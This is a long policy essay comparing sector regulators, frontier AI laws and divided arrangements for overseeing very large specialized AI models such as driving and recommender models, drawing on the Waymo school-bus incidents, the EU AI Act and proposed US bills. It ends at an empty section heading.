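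Existing law can also have gaps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares federal AI documents with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. Risks that fit an established legal category, such as privacy, usually get detailed guidance. Risks from several AI systems interacting get much less, although experts consider them more important. Two companies' robotaxis blocking each other at a junction would be a mild example. The study also finds that some sectors get too little attention for the danger they face. It nevertheless accepts the basic argument that existing safety standards may already cover many applications.

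### What an investigator needs after a driving failure

Besides its driving model, a self-driving car has sensors that can get dirty, a maintenance record, and sometimes a remote worker who gives it guidance. A sector regulator can examine all of these, while a frontier law applies mainly to the model and its developer.

An incident in Austin, Texas, illustrates the case for leaving specialized models to sector regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, describes it in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote assistance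 agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The model did fairly well at first, since it stopped and identified what it needed to check. Then a person gave it a wrong answer. But the car also accepted that answer while the stop arms were still extended, which may point to a fault in the driving software or in the rules for when a car should follow an agent's instructions.

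A month before the January incident, Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles over how they responded to school buses. It blamed a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). To a bystander, that fault would look just like the January incident, so an investigator needs records from inside the car and the assistance centre to tell them apart.

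Waymo makes the model and runs the cars, so it can provide most of these records. In the table's hypothetical case, one company instead makes the driving model and sells it to another, which runs the fleet.

| What the investigator needs to know | Who can supply it | Could the model's maker do so alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bus's lights and stop arms were on | The school district, from cameras on the bus | No |
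| What the car's sensors recorded, and whether they were clean and working | The fleet company | No |
| Why the model could not recognize the signals with confidence | The model's maker, using the car's recordings | Partly |
| What the remote agent saw, and why the answer was "No" | The fleet company | No |
| Why the car obeyed the agent with the stop arms still out | Both companies | Partly |
| Whether the car had the latest software fix | The fleet company | No, though it knows which fixes it released |
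| Why cars were driving near school buses at that hour | The fleet company's managers | No |

The dispute in the last row was real. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman recounts that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and Waymo refused. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. He also asks what should decide whether a company keeps operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking road rules, a question that no test of the model would settle.

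Remote staff can also matter after a crash. The NTSB found that when a Waymo car braked but still struck a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use such agents.

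This is the best argument for sector regulators, but it doesn't show that a model-level law would be useless. A road agency can inspect the whole car, but it still needs someone who understands the model inside. It would struggle to answer the question in the third row without the model's maker, and the answer affects every car with the same model. Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when many systems fail in the same way because they share a design.

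### Two sets of rules for one product

Companies complain that a second law means duplicate paperwork and confusion about who is in charge. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), European industry groups say that many firms already under sector rules, such as machinery makers that add AI-based safety functions, now face a "double or even triple layer of regulation". CLEPA, the European car-parts suppliers' group, says in *Driving AI adoption in automotive* that it wants the AI Act to build on the vehicle approval rules instead of duplicating them.

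These complaints are mainly about the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which can apply to a model of any size. They are weaker evidence about frontier laws, which would affect very few carmakers even without a generality test. US carmakers have also worried about model-level controls. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2023) asked the White House to consider existing oversight in heavily regulated industries. It also asked that any new import and export controls on AI exclude automotive uses unless a specific national-security concern required the controls.

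Conflict between regulators is the more serious problem. Suppose a frontier law covered the example model, and the developer found that cars using it were driving past stopped school buses. The road agency might want a fix in every car within days, while the frontier body might want two weeks to evaluate the modified model before release. If a car hit a child during those two weeks, each regulator could blame the other.

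Legislators could avoid this by giving the road agency the final say over urgent safety fixes, so the argument is strongest against overlapping laws that nobody has coordinated. The cost of duplication also matters less for very large models, because a company that can spend $260 million on a training run can afford to write a second incident report.

Responsibility is usually clearer for specialized models. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer and the company using the model often work together, and both can foresee what it might do wrong. That is harder if a carmaker fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model. US product-liability law generally holds the supplier of a part responsible if the part itself was defective, but fine-tuning changes the part, so a court may struggle to separate the original model's faults from those the carmaker introduced.

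### Small models that do serious harm

Some human-rights campaigners, as well as some investors, support rules about use. Van der Geest (2025), who works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues for them in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*. Her main example is a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It considered personal details such as dual nationality and income, and wrongly flagged many families. The agency pursued them for money they didn't owe. Some families were separated, and some people killed themselves.

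That algorithm would have fallen below any plausible compute threshold, but a rule about how agencies may investigate benefits fraud would have covered it, and would equally cover a large language model doing the same job. The same reasoning favours regulating cars rather than driving models, since a road-safety rule applies to a car whether a large model or a small distilled one steers it.

But the Dutch case is awkward for sector regulators, because a public agency was itself using the algorithm. A rule on use helps only if an independent body enforces it. Van der Geest wants requirements tailored to fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, as well as assessments of how a system affects people. She would also keep training compute as one factor among many. Her argument shows that a law on large models can't be the only AI law, which few supporters of frontier laws would dispute.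 It gives no reason to exempt a large driving model from an additional check if that check were useful.

### Approval before harm and recall after it

Critics say that sector regulators act too late. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a bus in Georgia. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. Austin's school district, which had counted at least 19 violations, reported more on 12 and 14 January.

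This objection applies to recall, but sector regulators can also require approval in advance. The FDA does so for many medical devices, Europe for new types of vehicle, and California requires permits for driverless cars. Before granting approval, an examiner could have tested how the car responded to a stopped school bus, and might well have found the first software fault. The same test would probably have missed the January failure unless it included the remote agents.

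Approval is difficult to apply to models that are updated after deployment. McDermid and colleagues note that safety checks have traditionally focused more on the decision to deploy a product than on later updates. A driving model can change considerably after approval, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new approval. If every update needed months of review, the fix for a school-bus fault would be delayed by months.

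Delay can also lead to more road deaths if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* cites the more than 278,000 people who died in US motor-vehicle crashes from 2018 to 2024. R Street, a free-market think tank, accepts that earlier legislation would not have prevented all of these deaths. If driverless cars had done 1% of the driving in those years, with 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would have prevented about 2,200 deaths. That is still a lot of people, but the estimate assumes driverless cars were ready for that much driving in 2018, which is doubtful.

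Frontier laws can apply earlier, during training, but most don't require government approval before release either. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules on use were impractical, the technology itself posed a severe and plausible risk, and the benefits outweighed the harms. The example model probably fails the first condition, because a road agency can test the car and limit where it drives.

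Recall works best for faults that show up a few at a time, and would be a poor defence against an update that made thousands of cars fail at once. A road agency could reduce that danger by requiring companies to try each major update on a small part of the fleet first, which it could do without regulating the model's training. The agency could do little if someone stole the model during training, but such a theft matters much less if the model can only drive a car.

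### Whether industry would capture the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. Sector regulators are clearly at risk, because they deal with the same companies for decades and exchange staff with them. Owens went from leading NHTSA to working for a company it regulates. His move shows how closely the agency and the industry are connected, though not that he did anything improper. The carmakers may have asked to have NHTSA as their only regulator because of its expertise, or because they expected it to be lenient.

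A central AI body might resist pressure from carmakers better, since it would deal with many other industries. But it would depend heavily on a few AI companies for technical knowledge and staff with experience of very large models. The White House framework already asks national-security agencies to consult frontier developers about the risks of their models. A body that relied on those developers' advice could come to share their view of which risks matter.

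There is little direct evidence either way. Writers for the conservative Federalist Society, arguing against an AI agency, point out that the US has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. A new agency would also have to share jurisdiction with existing ones, a difficulty raised in the AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*. Companies might then take their case to whichever regulator was friendlier.

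In road safety, the industry at least faces established opponents. Campaigners lobby for stricter rules, the Austin school district reported Waymo violations recorded by cameras on its own buses, and the NTSB publishes its findings separately from NHTSA. A central AI body would have few such outsiders checking its work on a driving model, because far more people can tell whether a car stopped for a bus than whether a model evaluation was sound.

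## The case for bringing specialized models under frontier AI law

A government could have the body that oversees the most powerful general-purpose models also oversee very large specialized models, instead of leaving them to sector regulators. Few people have argued for exactly this. Most advocates of frontier AI law have language models in mind, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) expressly limits its proposals to the largest multimodal foundation models, which are general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data. Some of the arguments for frontier AI law still apply to a model that only drives, though some of these apply better than others.

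### Proposals for a central body since 2014

In the earliest of these proposals, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo argued that US agencies were handling robotics piecemeal. The aviation agency dealt with drones, the road agency with driverless cars and the FDA with surgical robots, and each had to learn about similar technology largely on its own. Calo's commission would mainly have advised agencies, courts and legislators, and attracted engineers into government. The agencies would have kept responsibility for their own products.

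*An FDA for Algorithms* (Andrew Tutt, 2017) proposed a new federal agency that could set standards and, for the most dangerous algorithms, require evidence of safety before sale, as the FDA does for drugs. Tutt thought that lawsuits and criminal law were poorly suited to complex algorithms, and that dividing the work among states and existing agencies would lead to inconsistent rules and scattered expertise.

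*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, focused on "highly capable foundation models." It argued that these models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, are hard to make safe once people are using them, and can spread quickly if someone copies them. It proposed safety standards, reporting to government, and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers, which might include licensing. The paper discussed the weaknesses of existing agencies less than Calo or Tutt did. But the problems it described can begin before there is a product, when a road or drug agency has little to inspect.

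Calo and Tutt wrote about specialized systems but didn't propose duties based on training compute. Anderljung and colleagues proposed early oversight of models but left specialized ones out of their definition. Applying frontier law to the example model would bring early oversight to a specialized system.

### Pooling scarce experts

Very few people have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and AI companies can usually pay them much more than governments can. If every sector regulator tried to hire them, most would end up with teams too small to be useful.

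Suppose eight agencies each need five such experts, forty in total, but each agency sees a very hard case only once a year. A central team of ten could probably handle all eight cases and would learn more from them. For example, if a robot had lost a skill during fine-tuning, the team would know to look for the same problem in a car.

This argument applies fairly well to specialized models when the fault comes from training. Distillation can remove a rare skill from a driving model just as it can from a chatbot. The argument is weaker for other faults, because someone who knows why chatbots flatter their users may not know why a car misread a police officer's hand signal.

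A central body may also be short of experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release, and noted that developers could release their models anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore work only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish each evaluation on time. If it were already struggling to test language models, it would probably leave a driving model until last.

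The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but a post on the forum LessWrong is critical in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports this criticism. Its nine sections cover rulemaking, reporting, private verifiers and emergency orders, but none deals with the new office's staff or budget.

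### Abilities that a road test would miss

A road agency tests whether a car stops, yields and stays in its lane. It has no reason to test whether the car's AI model can also find weaknesses in computer networks. If the model could, the agency might approve the car without learning about this more dangerous ability.

This argument rests on the general claim that developers can't fully predict what a large model will be able to do. Belfield notes that people often learn of a model's abilities only after training, or even after release. But he is writing about general-purpose models, and separate tests are needed to find out whether specialized models also have cross-domain capabilities.

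The kind of output a specialized model produces also affects what it can do. The example model outputs only steering and braking. Even if it had learned a lot about computer networks, it couldn't type a command, so someone would have to retrain it or connect it to other software before it could attack a network.

A household robot that follows spoken instructions is a better case for frontier law. A product-safety agency would check how hard the robot grips and whether it stops when a child walks in front of it. The agency might never check whether the robot would help its owner mix dangerous chemicals, because ordinary appliances can't understand such a request. A robot built from a language model might understand it very well. An organization that already tests chatbots for this kind of help could test the robot too, although it would need to learn how to judge movements as well as text.

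### Training, theft and internal use

The example model takes 60 days to train, and no car uses it during that time. The developer may then spend months running it in simulation and using it to train smaller models. A sector regulator with authority only over vehicles can do little at this stage, and may not know that the model exists.

Belfield would fill this gap in steps. Developers of frontier models would first tell the government about planned training runs. Later, like operators of nuclear power plants, they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval before starting a run, as companies already do for rocket launches.

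The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs points to the danger that a general-purpose model might hack other companies while its developer is still testing it. Early oversight makes sense for such a model, but a driving model in a simulator can't hack other companies. Its internal use matters mainly because it may pass on mistakes to the smaller models used in cars, and the road agency can test those cars later.

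Theft is a more serious problem. A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, may give a thief a tool for cyberattacks. Someone who steals the example model's weights gains a very good driving system, which an army might adapt for military vehicles. The thief could also study the weights to find visual patterns that make the model misread a road sign. If thousands of cars used that model, or smaller models trained from it, the same pattern might cause errors in many of them.

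A road agency could require the company to guard against this, but it would need security experts who understand how thieves steal and misuse models. Companies may need help too. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could reliably keep out criminal gangs. He suggested that developers might eventually need support from intelligence agencies, which have much more experience than a road agency in defending against foreign states.

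### General models with specialized labels

A frontier law with a generality test gives developers a reason to describe their models as specialized. A company could train a large model to plan deliveries, read contracts, write software and answer customers' questions, then call it a "logistics model". If it persuaded regulators that it designed the model only for logistics, it would avoid the cost of audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also avoid the risk of fines for breaking those rules, which under the July FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day.

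A court could look at a company's plans, training data and sales material to see what it had designed, whatever the label said, but someone would first have to suspect that the label was false. If specialized models are outside frontier AI law, their developers have no duty to submit those records, so an honest driving company and a dishonest "logistics" company would look much the same from the outside.

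Monitoring data centres wouldn't solve this problem. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, so the method could reveal a secret run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP but not whether the company was training a driving model or a chatbot.

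This argument applies even if driving models are harmless, because a law may have to impose some requirements on harmless specialized models in order to find general-purpose ones with misleading labels. The burden could be small, since an inspector could look at a sample of the example model's training data and outputs, confirm that it only drives, and leave the rest to the road agency.

### Models without a regulator

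Some large models have no obvious regulator. The road agency clearly covers cars, but no US agency exists mainly to supervise recommendation feeds. In the EU, the European Commission supervises those of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. A company might also use a very large scientific model only in its own laboratory, so that nothing reaches a product regulator for years.

A frontier law could ensure that every large model has at least one regulator. Recommendation feeds, for example, have no agency of their own, but that is as much a reason to create one as to put recommenders under a frontier regulator.

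### The regulator in the three bills

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three frontier AI bills now before Congress or in draft would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens before release.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | What could happen before release |
|---|---|---|
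| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Every advanced model would need approval |

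The emergency power in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

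The SAFE draft would regulate development the most. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and CAISI could limit how quickly a model's capabilities grew or the resources a developer used to build it. These limits are meant for AI that speeds up AI research. If the law also covered the example model, CAISI could in principle limit how many chips a driving company used for its next version, although better driving does little to speed up AI research. Hashim and colleagues also note that most of the SAFE measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately.

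Congress hasn't settled on the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and another that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Trahan preferred Commerce because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it" instead of hidden among the national-security agencies. That openness would also help a road agency use a central body's findings in a public recall.

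### The White House task force

The administration has set up its own central body, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and given national security officials a more central role in it. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of and accountability for models. Ordinary road safety is not among them, though a fleet of driverless cars might conceivably count as critical infrastructure.

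In December the task force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by the end of the month each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Google and Meta also run very large recommender systems, but the commitments don't specify whether "model safety" includes them.

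None of these commitments requires companies to get the SI Force's approval before releasing a model. A separate measure, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary system of pre-release review for frontier models. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. In practice, the review may be closer to the licensing that Conner describes. The SI Force sets safety expectations for the companies, but there is no good public evidence that it decides which models they can release.

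This is a marked change from the administration's earlier position. In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal standard, and a month later he ordered work on a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In its March 2026 framework, the White House opposed any new federal body with power to make AI rules. As late as 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The industry accord and the executive order followed two weeks later.

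The task force formally fits the earlier policy because it relies on voluntary pledges and isn't a new rulemaking agency. But the administration now has a central body that deals with models and their developers instead of particular uses, so in substance it has accepted part of the case for frontier law. It would still leave specialized models to existing agencies.

Voluntary review can also be unpredictable. In August the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) criticized the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), Warner and four other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, argued that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act four months later.

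### Duties written for other dangers

The main objection is that frontier laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so their duties might achieve very little for a specialized model. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI notes that Trahan attributed her support for legislation to the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. A law with that origin would probably not suit a video recommender.

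Suppose Congress removed the generality test from the July FRONTIER Act, and a large platform trained a recommender with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, report on the model before release and pay for an annual audit. If it were big enough, it would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The company could truthfully write that its recommender can't help anyone make a weapon and can't launch a cyberattack. The auditor would confirm that the company had followed its framework, but nobody would have to check whether the feed steered teenagers toward videos about self-harm.

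The bill counts only harm from a single incident, so even a large number of deaths might not meet its definition if they happened separately. For example, a recommender could contribute to 200 suicides over three years without meeting it.

Badly coordinated coverage could even make it harder to stop a dangerous driving model. Under the July bill, federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. If an update made thousands of cars run red lights, the road agency would presumably rely on its separate power over vehicle defects. But the company's lawyers might argue that only the Commerce Secretary could act against a danger that serious, and the dispute could delay action.

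Supporters of compute thresholds can partly answer this by using compute only as an initial filter, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes. A harmless recommender would then face only a test. That would reduce the burden, but it wouldn't make the law better at protecting teenagers. Congress could add duties about harmful feeds, but those duties should then apply to smaller recommenders too, which would make the law look much more like platform law than frontier law.

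The argument about misleading labels holds up best against this reply, because it concerns whether a model really is specialized. It justifies a duty to register large models and a power to inspect them, but not the full set of frontier duties for a model that passes inspection.

The argument about expertise also holds, but it supports a central expert staff more than a central regulator. In 2010 the road agency brought in NASA engineers to investigate whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate by themselves. NASA supplied knowledge the agency lacked, and the agency kept its authority over the cars. Calo's commission could have supplied expertise in the same way without putting new duties on the developers of driving models.

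A model's hidden abilities justify duties under frontier AI law only if those abilities are plausible and usable. A household robot built from a language model meets this standard, and a car that keeps its base model's ability to write and reason may too. A model trained only to steer and brake probably doesn't, unless tests show otherwise.

Theft is the one pre-release concern that still applies to specialized models. The July FRONTIER Act treats any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident, even if no catastrophe follows. That reporting duty would be useful for the example model, but rules about deception during training or dangerous internal use would add little.

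The argument about missing regulators is the weakest, at least for recommenders, because a frontier law would give them a regulator with the wrong duties. It is much stronger for a very large model that designs proteins, which might help someone make a biological weapon long before any drug regulator saw a product. Frontier laws address this kind of danger. Yet a developer could argue that a model built only to design proteins isn't "designed for generality of output", which would put it outside the American laws however much compute it used. The laws would then be under-inclusive, because they would miss models that pose the risk they are meant to reduce. Legislators could avoid this by reviving Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, without bringing in every large model that drives a car or ranks videos.

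## The case for dividing the work between sector regulators and a central body

A road agency can judge a car better than a central AI body can, but it can't easily find out what happened during a 60-day training run. That suggests dividing the work, and proposals for doing so vary widely. The European Union has one regulator for general-purpose models and others for the products and platforms that use AI. An American proposal would strengthen existing agencies, which could then share technical staff. Alternatively, a central body could supervise whole companies, or set strict limits on large-scale AI and exempt narrow systems.

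### The European division by layer

The AI Act puts the European Commission in sole charge of general-purpose models, which it oversees through its AI Office. Product law covers cars and machines, and the Digital Services Act covers recommender systems on the largest platforms. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of these boundaries.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, companies must follow the Act's rules for high-risk AI as well as the product law. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the only parts that do apply are the rule that classifies a system as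 high-risk, a new article on real-world testing, and a block of articles that mostly amend other laws. Under those amendments, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

A national vehicle-approval authority would therefore act first on a car that uses the example model, and it would hold the test results and safety documents. The AI Office would have no file on the model, because a model that only steers and brakes isn't general-purpose. For this model, Europe's division of the work gives much the same result as leaving everything to the sector regulator.

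The division matters more when a driving model comes from a language model. Suppose Waymo brought its cars to the EU. The AI Office would supervise Gemini, which Waymo used in training. The omnibus also gives the AI Office sole charge, under the AI Act, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same corporate group, and Waymo and Google both belong to Alphabet. But it exempts every product in Annex I from this rule, so the approval authority would still handle the car.

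The final text moved only machinery, which includes factory robots, from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament had wanted to move every product in Section A, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Moving machinery reduces the double regulation that European industry groups complained about. Most of the requirements remain, because the Commission must write matching ones into machinery law, including duties to manage risks, keep records and report serious incidents. Those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Carmakers may face looser requirements, because the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account for vehicles.

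The new boundary could still cause disputes. A factory robot is plainly a machine, but a small robot that plays with children may be a toy, and a household robot with Wi-Fi may also count as radio equipment. Toys and radio equipment both stayed in Section A, so two companies could put the same model into similar robots and have to follow different rules. The Commission can narrow the difference, because by August 2027 it must specify where the product laws in Section A already protect people equally well and limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

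Sharing information is a more serious problem. The AI Act lets a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, ask the AI Office for help if it can't get information about a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, this provision is not one of the few that apply to cars, or one of those the Commission must copy into machinery law. An approval authority might suspect that a car misread a sign because of a fault in its base model, yet have no formal way to make the AI Office investigate. The carmaker would see the crashes, but only the developer of the base model could retrain it, so both companies could follow their own rules without the fault being fixed.

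The Commission already enforced the Digital Services Act against very large platforms, and the omnibus made its AI Office responsible for also enforcing the AI Act for any AI system inside them. Officials are to start with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. The platform team would therefore be the first to examine a video recommender as large as the example model.

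That team can get technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the Commission's research centre. Its data scientists and social scientists study how platforms' algorithms behave and help officials check the platforms' own risk assessments. The Centre can't fine a platform or order it to change a feed, so the technical experts and the people with legal power remain separate.

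Although the platform team and the AI Office both belong to the Commission, they can't share files freely. Under the preamble to the European Union regulation, officials can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose the platform team obtained an internal study showing that a feed exploited vulnerable teenagers. The AI Act bans some systems that exploit people because of their age, but the AI Office would have to get the company's consent to use the study or demand it again under its own powers. The AI Office can inspect offices and copy records. If a company refuses, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

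National authorities have lost some control in exchange. If one of them suspects that a large platform's recommender breaks the AI Act, it must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. How well this arrangement works depends heavily on how many people the AI Office can hire. The regulation entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

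### Sector agencies with shared evaluators

Alex Engler's Brookings paper, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, bases its proposal for the United States on existing agencies. It mainly concerns algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Engler thought these were too varied for one central regulator, but that the agencies responsible for each field often lacked the power to examine them.

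Under Engler's plan, an agency could issue administrative subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence that don't need a judge's prior approval. It could use them to get a company's data, code, trained model and documents, and to interview people about how the company built and used the system. The agency could also write binding rules for a category of algorithm if it first showed that the category could harm people's access to health care, opportunities or essential services, affected a large number of people, and fell within the agency's existing field. Engler suggests a minimum of perhaps 500,000 people, or a quarter of a particular group, such as the workers in one occupation. The size of the model wouldn't matter. Only one agency could regulate each category, to prevent overlap.

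Engler's main objection to a central regulator is that it would separate algorithms from the people who work with them. In the school-bus incident in Austin, for example, a central body would examine why the car accepted the remote agent's wrong answer, and the road agency would examine why the agent gave it. Neither could fully explain the incident without the other's evidence.

The proposal would not cover the example model. Engler leaves physical products such as cars and medical devices to their own regulators, and he excludes film recommendation systems because most have too little effect on society. He thinks a new agency might be worth considering for online platforms. Still, Congress could give a road agency similar powers over driving models without adopting the rest of the plan.

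Agencies would also need people who could use these powers. The Brookings proposal doesn't solve this, and Engler suggests adding money, hiring programmes or "centralized resources and expertise". He doesn't describe what a central team would do, but it could run tests for which an agency lacks staff or chips. For example, the road agency could open an investigation and subpoena the driving model. Central evaluators would test the model and report their findings, and the agency would then decide whether to order a recall. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency already does similar work for one group of enforcers, and a body like Britain's AI Security Institute could do it for several.

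The road agency would act first and keep the records, while the evaluators would see only what it passed on. Engler would require agencies to protect trade secrets, so Congress would have to state clearly that agencies could share subpoenaed material with the evaluators. Someone would also have to decide which cases came first if the road agency and the FDA both needed a model tested in the same week, because the same few people would do both tests.

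This design works much less well before a product exists. An agency could subpoena only algorithms that significantly affect something it regulates. The example model affects no roads during its 60 days of training, so the agency might not even know about it.

Rules would take longer still. Engler cites a 2009 review of 16 cases by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that making a rule took four years on average. A self-driving company could replace its model several times in that time. A road agency could partly avoid the problem by writing rules about results, such as stopping for school buses, because those would still make sense after the technology changed.

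### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI law to companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They take no position on how strict the duties should be. The duties could range from publishing information to the close inspection that nuclear plants face. They thought American AI law would most likely come from the states. If Congress instead made a central body responsible for these companies, that body could act before a particular model existed, because the law would also cover companies that planned to spend $1 billion in the current year. It could hold information about a company's security, staff and decisions as well as its models.

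They prefer this approach partly because models are hard to count. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine them, so a duty to report every new model leads to arguments about what "new" means. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report separately before making an unusually risky decision. That would also suit self-driving companies, which often update their software but make few updates important enough to need a report.

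A company that spends $3 billion a year on chatbots and $2 billion on driving models would come under the law because of its chatbot spending alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law's duties to cover a company's risky activities as a whole, so the central body could reasonably ask how the company protects the driving models' weights. It could also ask whether a language model was writing the driving software or choosing the training data, since a fault in one model can spread to others. But these duties would mostly concern dangers such as deception, sabotage and cyberattacks, so the road agency would still have to decide how well the cars must drive.

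Access to the whole company would also help detect misleading labels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed, proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's training processes, interview its staff and see how it divides its computing power among projects. An auditor with such access could check fairly easily whether a "driving" run was really training a chatbot. However, Brundage and colleagues designed these audits for developers of leading general-purpose systems, so a company that made only driving models would have no such auditor.

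The result is stranger if the same company spends $800 million on chatbots and $4 billion on driving. It then falls outside the law, because driving research doesn't count toward the $1 billion threshold. Like a company that trains only driving models, it would deal only with the road agency, which might have no power to ask about security during training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another possible trigger, under which a law would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP and would regulate the whole company. Without a generality test, this would bring the maker of the example model under the law. The company would have to report on dangers that a driving model probably doesn't pose, and the law would again depend on compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor guide to risk.

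Companies might try to avoid the spending limit by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat closely linked firms as one employer. There are also so few leading AI developers that an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

These methods are good for adding up a group's spending, but they don't settle how far the group's duties should extend. Google would qualify as a large AI developer, but Waymo is a separate company. If Google had to report security breaches, legislators would need to decide whether it also had to report a breach at Waymo. Without a clear answer, Waymo might report the same breach to two regulators, or to neither.

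### Central limits with exemptions for narrow AI

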